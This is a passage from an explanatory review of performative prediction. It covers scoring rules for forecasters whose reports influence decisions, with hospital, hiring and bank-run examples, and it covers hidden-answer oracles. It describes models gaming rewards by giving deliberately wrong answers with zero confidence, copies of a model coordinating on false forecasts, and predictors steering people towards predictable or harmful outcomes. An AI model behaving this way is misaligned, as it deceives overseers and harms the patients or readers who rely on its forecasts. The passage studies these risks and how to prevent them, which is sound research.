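This is a serious limitation for human forecasters, since managers usually consult several people because they know different things. In *Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI*, Hudson (2024) wrote that after extensive work on the problem, he thought a solution was unlikely to exist without unrealistic assumptions. He considered the problem less urgent for AI systems, where one model can supply both forecasts, and reported that different information made no difference in his simulations. But the dropout used in those simulations creates random differences between forecasts, whereas Mia gains from a large error that she knows about in advance.

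Using two copies of one model raises a different difficulty. They gain nothing by colluding, because their scores always sum to zero, but they also lose nothing if both tell the same lie. The lie is unstable only because each copy can score higher by correcting it while the other doesn't. If a copy reasons that the other will report whatever it reports, it expects a score of zero from every report and has no incentive to be honest. Hudson answers that a copy that follows causal decision theory would treat the other's report as fixed and correct the lie. He regards ensuring that a model reasons this way as an open problem.

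Indifferent copies might also have some other reason to prefer an action. A small shared interest in seeing B hired would then be enough for them to coordinate on a false forecast.

### Is there a simpler way to use two forecasters?

When Hudson first presented the idea online in 2023, Oesterheld asked what it added to a more obvious scheme. The manager could ask Mia to recommend an action and pay her a share of the result, then ask Tom to forecast the outcome of that action and pay him by an ordinary proper score. Tom can't affect the choice, so he has no reason to lie. The manager gets the best action Mia knows of and a full forecast for it. Unlike Hudson's scheme, this one works even when Mia and Tom have different beliefs.

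Hudson replied that the manager would need a utility function to calculate Mia's payment. If people could specify what they want that precisely, they could train an AI system to maximise it directly. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that this kind of payment can fail when the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or how he reports it. For instance, a forecaster paid according to the manager's reported satisfaction has a reason to recommend actions that lead to the manager being flattered or threatened.

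Oesterheld answered that under the older methods the manager only has to value the one outcome that actually happens, whereas in Hudson's scheme the manager has to compare entire probability distributions, which can be enormous. Hudson thought it safer for a person to look at those distributions and choose than to leave the choice to a specified utility function. Oesterheld pointed out that the manager can do this under the older methods too, by asking for a full table, choosing from it, and paying based on the resulting utility. He also worried that forecasters would look for actions whose forecasts appeal to a human reader, whether or not the actions are good.

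Oesterheld did concede one advantage of Hudson's scheme, that it works for preferences that don't fit expected utility. He didn't consider this very important, because he finds expected utility much more plausible than the alternatives.

Oesterheld's scheme looks better for a company that can measure its profit, because it is simpler and allows the two forecasters to have different information. Hudson's is better when nobody can reliably quantify the result, provided that the forecasters are equally well informed and the manager can understand their forecasts.

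### Making the forecasts small enough to read

Hudson has since founded Principled Agents, a research nonprofit that started with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. Its researchers address oversized forecasts in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) by looking for the simplest grouping of outcomes that gives the decision maker all the relevant information.

In their example, a manager can keep old software or install a new version. The possible results are worth 10 (exceeds the target), 9 (meets it), 5 (minor failure) and 0 (major failure). When the forecaster lists all four separately, the old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new version 7.45. If the forecaster groups some results together, the manager treats the results within a group as equally likely. The old software still looks better when only the two successes are combined, but the new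 version looks better, by 7.75 to 7.4, when the two failures are combined as well. The manager therefore needs three groups, which are success, minor failure and major failure.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably get a single forecaster to choose the right grouping, because the manager can't tell whether a simple grouping leaves out something important. With two forecasters, Mia proposes a grouping and Tom may split it further. Mia earns more for a simpler grouping, but if Tom's split changes the manager's decision, she pays him a penalty larger than the most she could gain from simplicity. She does best by proposing the simplest grouping for which no further split would change the decision. Another theorem combines this with zero-sum scoring so that the forecasters also report honest probabilities for the action taken, again assuming that they share the same beliefs.

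Two experiments tested the grouping method, using the same model for both forecasters. In the first, a model learned to reveal just enough of a handwritten digit for another model to recognise it. It revealed 35 pixels on average, and the other model was right more than 98.5% of the time. In the second, Claude Opus 5 chose tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better. Given a plain request, Opus chose nearly 14 tests. Telling Opus to act as though the grouping method were being used to score it led to fewer tests and more accurate decisions than the ordinary prompts did.

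Training on these rewards led six of eight open models to use fewer tests, with little loss of accuracy in most cases. Both settings test whether a model can pick out relevant information, but neither involves scoring forecasts about actions that nobody takes.

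## When a predictor's reports amount to choosing actions

In the hiring example, the manager asks about each developer separately, so everyone can see that the forecasts inform a choice. Many decision makers instead ask for a single number and follow a fixed rule for acting on it. A forecaster who knows the rule therefore chooses the action through the number she reports.

### A hospital that acts on one number

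*Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because if it is 70% or lower, they get no extra care and 90% of them die, and if it is higher, they get the care and only 20% die.

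| Forecast chance of death | Extra care | Actual chance of death | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | −0.16 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.74 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | −0.30 |

The forecaster gets her best score by reporting exactly 70%, the highest number that still leads the hospital to withhold care. That forecast is wrong by 20 points, whereas 71% would be wrong by 51. If she cares only about her score, she will therefore lead the hospital to withhold care, although more patients die without it.

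The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each treatment, and choose the treatment with the lower forecast chance of death. There is now an accurate answer, 90% without extra care and 20% with it. But the forecaster expects a score of 0.68 if the hospital provides the care and 0.82 if it doesn't. She therefore does best by reporting a truthful 90% without care and a false figure above 90% with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody can check the false figure, and the patients die at the same rate as before. Scoring two equally informed forecasters against each other would remove her reason to lie.

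Boeken and colleagues prove that an accurate conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it is conditional on, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The hospital would violate this condition if nurses tried less hard with patients whose forecasts were bad. They also prove that someone who knows only which variables can influence which can be sure an accurate forecast exists only if the condition holds.

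A single forecast can also be accurate if the decision maker responds to it gradually. Suppose the hospital gives extra care by lottery, with a probability that rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 60% to one at a forecast of 80%. At a forecast of 66.7%, a third of the patients get the care and 66.7% of them all die, so the forecast is accurate. But its expected score is only 0.56. At a forecast of 60%, nobody gets the care and 90% die, and the expected score is 0.64. The lottery therefore makes an honest forecast possible, but the forecaster can still expect a higher score from an inaccurate one.

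### Why the best report is usually inaccurate

A forecast that is still accurate after its own effect on the outcome is called a fixed point. Some situations have several. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the paper publishes a chance of p, the actual chance of a run becomes

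f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, the best report is 100%, which is not a fixed point. It frightens readers enough to make the chance of a run 94.6%, for an expected score of 0.89. Reporting an accurate 10% would score 0.82.

The reason lies in how the expected score changes as the report changes. For two outcomes, its slope at p is

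G″(p) × (f(p) − p) + G′(p) × f′(p)

The first term rewards the forecaster for moving her report towards the actual chance. The second rewards her for making the event easier to predict. Here f′(p) is her influence, meaning how many points the actual chance moves for each point she adds to the report. At the best report, unless that is 0% or 100%, the two terms cancel, and so

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

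The error is zero only if her influence is zero or G is flat at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a score-maximising report strictly between the extremes is almost never a fixed point. They also prove that every strictly proper score has cases where the only fixed point isn't the best report, even though the world dampens the forecast's influence.

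Under the quadratic score, the forecaster's best report p differs from the actual chance f(p) by f′(p) × (p − ½). If a forecast of 70% would be accurate, and the actual chance moves by one point for every five points she changes her report, her best report is 76.7% and the actual chance is then 71.3%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived a formula for this case. The forecaster overstates chances above 50% and understates those below.

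Chan's remedy is to audit forecasters. If audits fined a forecaster, on average, as much as the score penalises an error of the same size, her best report in this example would fall from 76.7% to 72.5%. No fine can bring it to exactly 70% while she is also paid a strictly proper score. Audits combined with a flat salary can, but the auditors then need a way to recognise a wrong forecast. Chan also didn't know how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

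Auditors also have to decide what the right forecast is. In another of Chan's models, a confident forecast makes an election closer because the favourite's supporters stay at home. If a candidate would have an 80% chance of winning without any forecast, publishing 80% reduces that chance to about 69%. Chan counts 80% as the honest report, though it isn't a fixed point.

### How large the error can be

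Oesterheld and colleagues' general bound on the error is the influence times the steepness of G, divided by G's curvature, which are the same three quantities as in the formula above. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, the error can't exceed half the influence. If the only fixed point is 51% and the influence is 0.5, for example, the best report is 100%, which raises the actual chance to 75.5%. The error is then 24.5 percentage points, close to the limit of 25.

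With only two outcomes, the decision maker can make the error as small as desired by choosing a score whose G has high curvature relative to its steepness. For example, an exponential G such as e^(20x) has a ratio of steepness to curvature of 1/20 everywhere, so an influence of 0.2 leads to an error of at most one percentage point. However, this makes the stakes very uneven. A small error near 75% would cost the forecaster about 22,000 times as much as the same error near 25%. Every score that guarantees such small errors has uneven stakes, and the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

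Such a score also makes the forecaster prefer one fixed point to another. In the bank example, an exponential score that rises with the chance of a run would favour a report near 90%, and its mirror image would favour one near 10%. The newspaper can choose the second score only because it knows that bank runs are bad.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every response with a given influence. The three-outcome case shows why. The possible forecasts form a triangle crossed by contour lines of equal G. Along a contour, the ratio of curvature to steepness depends on how sharply the contour bends, and contours that bent sharply everywhere would be too small to cover the triangle. When the influence is small, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to it.

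Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using the quadratic score and 948 randomly generated linear responses. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the actual probabilities, was 0.10, which is like wrongly shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The best report was on average 0.15 from the fixed point, and more than 0.21 from it in a quarter of the cases. The errors were usually far below the theoretical limit for the influence involved. Errors of this size are ordinary for random responses, but real readers don't respond at random, and nobody knows how strongly people would react to a trusted predictor.

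### Charging only for the error

Under the quadratic score with two outcomes, a forecaster who reports p when the actual chance is q expects G(q) − 2(p − q)², where G(q) is her expected score for an accurate report. The first term gives her a reason to influence q, and the second gives her a reason to report it accurately. Boeken and colleagues propose using only the second term, which they call the divergence. It is zero for an accurate forecast, however unpredictable the event is.

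The hospital can't observe q, but it can estimate the squared error from several patients who received the same treatment under the same forecast. If a share s of n patients die and the forecast was p, the estimate is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

The subtraction corrects for luck, since even an accurate forecast will rarely match the share exactly. Suppose the forecast is 90% and eight of ten patients die. The squared difference is 0.01, the correction is about 0.018, and the forecaster receives a credit of about 0.008. With some other groups of ten, she would pay a charge. If 90% is accurate, the charges and credits average to zero.

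In the bank example, all three fixed points now have an expected charge of zero, so the AI gains nothing by causing a run. In the hospital, the forecaster no longer gains by getting the staff to withhold care, but she doesn't lose by it either, because she isn't penalized for reporting 95% for a treatment nobody receives. Honesty about all the treatments is strictly best only if each one has some chance of being used.

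The method also works only if the question has an accurate answer. If the hospital asked for a single number and used the 70% threshold, a forecaster charged for her squared error would still report 70%, because every other report has a larger error.

Inverse-probability payments work for a single decision, but the decision maker has to know how likely each action was to be taken, or estimate that probability without bias. Boeken and colleagues aren't sure that an unbiased estimate is possible. Charging for the divergence doesn't require those probabilities, but it needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, so it suits a hospital with many similar patients better than a manager who hires one developer once.

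Boeken and colleagues resorted to estimates because no ordinary score is proper for every way people might respond to forecasts. The responses that prove this can be perverse. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and the alternative has a 10% chance. People choose the first action if the forecast for the alternative is within two points of 10%, and otherwise choose the alternative. A forecaster who reports 13% for the alternative has an expected score of 0.82, while one who truthfully reports 10% has an expected score of 0.50, because people then choose the first action. A decision maker who controls the decision rule can avoid responding like this, but a newspaper that publishes a forecast can't control how its readers respond.

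### Whether a steering forecaster has goals

A forecaster who can bring about any action, and who maximises a proper score, acts as if she ranked actions by G. If a machine trained on such a score had preferences about what happens in the world, they would often differ from those of someone who maximises expected utility, who gives each outcome a value and averages those values by probability. Under the quadratic score, G is 1 if a patient is certain to live, 1 if the patient is certain to die, and 0.5 if the chances are equal. Someone who maximises expected utility and values the two outcomes equally would value an even chance of each just as much, so no assignment of values reproduces the forecaster's ranking. The same is true for any symmetric, strictly proper score. Under some asymmetric scores, G always rises with the chance of survival, and the forecaster ranks treatments as someone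 would who only wanted the patient to live. With three or more outcomes, though, no strictly convex G gives the ranking of someone who maximises expected utility. Such a person is indifferent between some pairs of different gambles and any mixture of the two, whereas G is always lower for a mixture of two different gambles with equal G than for either gamble alone.

The predictor does maximise expected utility over pairs of report and outcome, where the utility of reporting p when ω happens is the payment S(p, ω). She wants her report to match the event, so her dislike of uncertain events depends on whether she learns the outcome before reporting. If a coin toss decides whether the patient lives, she expects a score of 1 if she can see the coin before reporting and 0.5 if she has to report first.

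Paying a forecaster a share of the result is different, because her expected payment is then the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values, as in ordinary expected utility. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that if people could specify the outcomes they wanted, they could reward predictions that bring them about. But this would amount to building an agent instead of a predictor.

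A machine that steered towards predictability could do harm without having values about outcomes. It would favour death for one patient and survival for another, depending on which was more certain. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the same tendency on a larger scale, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They don't expect human judgement to be a reliable safeguard. If people refuse to act on forecasts of bad futures, a steering predictor can score better by finding predictable futures that only look good. People may also help bring about a future they dislike. For example, each investor who reads that a share price will fall does better to sell, although investors as a group would prefer the price to stay up.

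All of this describes a predictor that accounts for the effects of its reports when choosing them. Hubinger and colleagues call this plausible and potentially dangerous, but they don't assume that trained models generally do it.

### Learning from outcomes without steering them

The most common way to train a predictor is to compare its forecasts with recorded outcomes and treat those records as fixed. In the formula for the slope of the expected score, this keeps the first term, which pulls the forecast towards the data, and omits the second, which rewards the predictor for changing the event. A predictor trained this way stops changing only at a fixed point, where its forecast equals the actual chance of the event.

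*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the process as a cycle in which developers optimise a model and its release changes the data. If the first published forecast in the bank example is 50%, the chance of a run becomes 47.6%. The retrained model then forecasts 47.6%, which lowers the chance again, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, they rise to 90%.

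Researchers call such a fixed point performatively stable. Whether retraining reached 10% or 90% depended on the first forecast, not on the score. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than maximising the score over a report's effects, because the final forecasts are accurate and the fixed point isn't selected for a purpose. A first forecast above 60% is still bad for the bank. In the hospital example, retraining never settles. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care and a death rate of 20%, so the next forecast is 20%, the extra care stops, and the death rate returns to 90%.

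Conditional forecasts fix this too. If the hospital's records include both treatments, and the condition about hidden factors holds, one round of training gives forecasts of 90% without care and 20% with it, and later rounds don't change them. That condition often fails in real records. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites the example of a model that predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients. The patients with asthma had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had treated them less because of the forecast, it would have harmed them, even though nobody designed or trained the model to steer the hospital's decisions.

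Reinforcement learning on live forecasts brings the second term back, because it makes high-scoring reports more likely in future, including those that scored well by changing the event. The simulated forecasters in Wang and Pfeiffer's urn experiments learned this way, and some of them learned to lie.

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways in which steering could arise even if nobody deliberately trains a model on the effects of its forecasts:

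- The model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, either because developers built it to or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks, might select among models. Companies, for instance, might keep whichever model has the best record.
- A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once its forecasts can affect outcomes.
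- Developers might create powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradients.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that historical data are a weak safeguard against the third. A model's own forecasts never influenced the events in its training data, so predicting those events did not require the model to consider such influence. But the data also contained no case in which a forecast should have influenced an event and failed to, so nothing taught the model to ignore its influence. The data probably do include people reasoning about how their own predictions will affect what happens, and the model may have learned to reason the same way.

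### Experiments on whether training finds the incentive

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the training method would tend to find that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the trained program behaves that way. The theorems about scoring rules concern only whether an incentive is present.

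In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned the trick, because a copy that happened to make the high prediction had an easier next round and so was more likely to be kept.

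A second test had programs play a game against their own previous move. Cooperating lowered a program's immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the programs to maximize only the immediate reward, so they should never have cooperated. Population-based training again led many of them to cooperate. A standard method called Q-learning did too in three of five runs, even though it involves no selection among copies. A program that usually repeats its moves tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so Q-learning can wrongly attribute the higher rewards to the current move.

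Moving programs between separate copies of the environment largely solved the problem in these tests, since a program that had made the next round easier was no longer there to benefit. This method didn't work well in a simulated news service, where programs predicted what users would click. There, population-based training produced more accurate programs but also changed users' interests more and drove more of them away. Among equally accurate programs, population-based training caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60%. A weak predictor may therefore pass a test that a stronger one trained in the same way would fail.

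Recent work on language models provides a closer parallel to decision scoring rules. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that reasoning models commonly receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so researchers have tried scoring that confidence with a proper scoring rule. The event being forecast is then "my answer is correct", which the model controls by choosing the answer. It can therefore get a perfect forecasting score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

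The table compares this with giving an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct and honestly saying so.

| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty for misjudged confidence | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 point if correct, plus the quadratic penalty | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 point if correct, plus the logarithmic score | −0.19 | 0 |

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell to nearly zero when researchers trained them on the logarithmic or quadratic score alone. The models had learned the behaviour that scored well, much as a lone forecaster would steer the manager towards a developer who is sure to be late.

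The second row of the table is a remedy that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits to Damani and colleagues at MIT. A model that states a confidence of q receives 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong. This is the same payment that Othman and Sandholm found for a recommended action in 2010, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. The logarithmic score doesn't work as well with the one-point reward, because a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct would still do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

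These results are good evidence that a trained model can learn to make events more predictable when doing so raises its score. This was easy to learn, however, because the model controlled the event directly and was rewarded immediately. To influence what a hospital does, a model would have to know how the staff respond to forecasts, and training would have to reward it for the result.

Other experiments have trained language models to predict their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned four models on records of how each had behaved. The models became better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so a prediction could be accurate about the model before fine-tuning and wrong about the model after it. A single round of retraining on the bank's data has the same flaw.

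A model could also get better at predicting its own behaviour by becoming easier to predict. *Looking Inward* (2024) checked for this by comparing trained and untrained models on prompts chosen so that their behaviour was about equally varied. The trained models' advantage remained, so greater predictability doesn't explain it. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to follow its own stated rules did make it more predictable. An outside predictor that couldn't see the rules improved from 73.0% accuracy to 78.5%. But another way of training behaviour raised the figure to 81.5%, so the increase isn't evidence that the model was trying to make itself predictable. No one acted on the model's forecasts in these self-prediction tests, so they don't show whether a model would steer someone who did.

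### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

If a predictor might use its forecasts to influence which action is taken, one option is to score it only when its forecast can't influence anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. With some small probability, the answer is erased before anyone sees it, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle by applying a proper scoring rule to the answer and what happened. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle receives no reward. Its best report is therefore its true expectation of what will happen if nobody reads the report. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this arrangement as a causal diagram in which no path leads from the published answer to the oracle's reward.

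Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 if the network published 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling. The network learned to forecast almost perfectly what the companies would have earned without publication, but its published forecasts remained wrong about what they then earned.

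This kind of wrong forecast can be useful in the hospital. Suppose the staff give no extra care without a forecast. The oracle then reports a 90% risk of death, the staff respond by providing the care, and 20% of the patients die. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues more generally that people who ask about risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

But the benefit depends on what the staff do by default. If they give extra care whenever they hear nothing, the oracle truthfully reports 20%, which is the risk of death with that care. Under the 70% rule, the staff treat this as the risk without extra care, so they withhold it and 90% of the patients die.

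To avoid this, the hospital could ask for a forecast for each treatment, but it would then have to use each treatment in some of the cases where the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about asking whether a medical treatment will work, since someone has to try the treatment when the answer is hidden. The hidden-answer design then becomes a form of random choice, close to Dynomight's proposal to let bets stand only when a die roll and a coin flip determined the decision.

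Suppose the hospital hides the answer 1% of the time and then tosses a coin between the treatments, so it uses the worse-looking treatment in 0.5% of cases. It could instead show the answer every time, choose the worse-looking treatment with probability 0.5%, and pay by inverse probability. To give the forecaster the same average incentive, the hidden-answer design must multiply her score by 200 whichever treatment the coin selects. Inverse-probability payment multiplies it by 200 only when the hospital uses the unlikely treatment, so her income varies less.

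Hiding the forecasts prevents them from affecting patients directly, for instance by discouraging the nurses. Inverse-probability payment prevents a forecaster from gaining by influencing the choice of treatment, but she could still gain from such direct effects if her forecast were published. Both designs depend on the hospital keeping its promise, which means giving some patients a treatment that looks worse.

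Hiding answers also protects against only one predictor at a time. If the hospital responded to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first would forecast what happens after people read the second's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask the question again after an erasure. The automatic scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate.

Hubinger and colleagues consider an easier version for a model that has already been trained. The user asks the model to predict a world in which people ignore its output, instead of actually hiding some answers. But people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may predict a world in which something strange has happened, such as a hostile AI taking control. The user could describe people who had promised to ignore the output if a random number generator produced a certain number. This makes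 ignoring it less strange, but the model might still give weight to the possibility that someone had tampered with the generator.

Even if nobody reads a model's forecast, people may read one from a similar model that reasons in the same way. If the model treats the two forecasts as linked, it could still look for a forecast that makes itself come true. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the user probably has to ask about worlds without powerful AI. Asking about the past helps because a forecast can't change what has already happened, but the model may know too much about what did happen to imagine an alternative properly.

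Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor that never considers the effects of its own forecasts, which they call consequence-blindness. This property is hard to define because a forecast can affect the world through its readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, and through the questions people ask next. A model that followed causal decision theory would ignore its correlations with similar models, but it would still consider the effects it causes through its readers. They mention a stricter variant that ignores those effects too, but they think it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a model learns.
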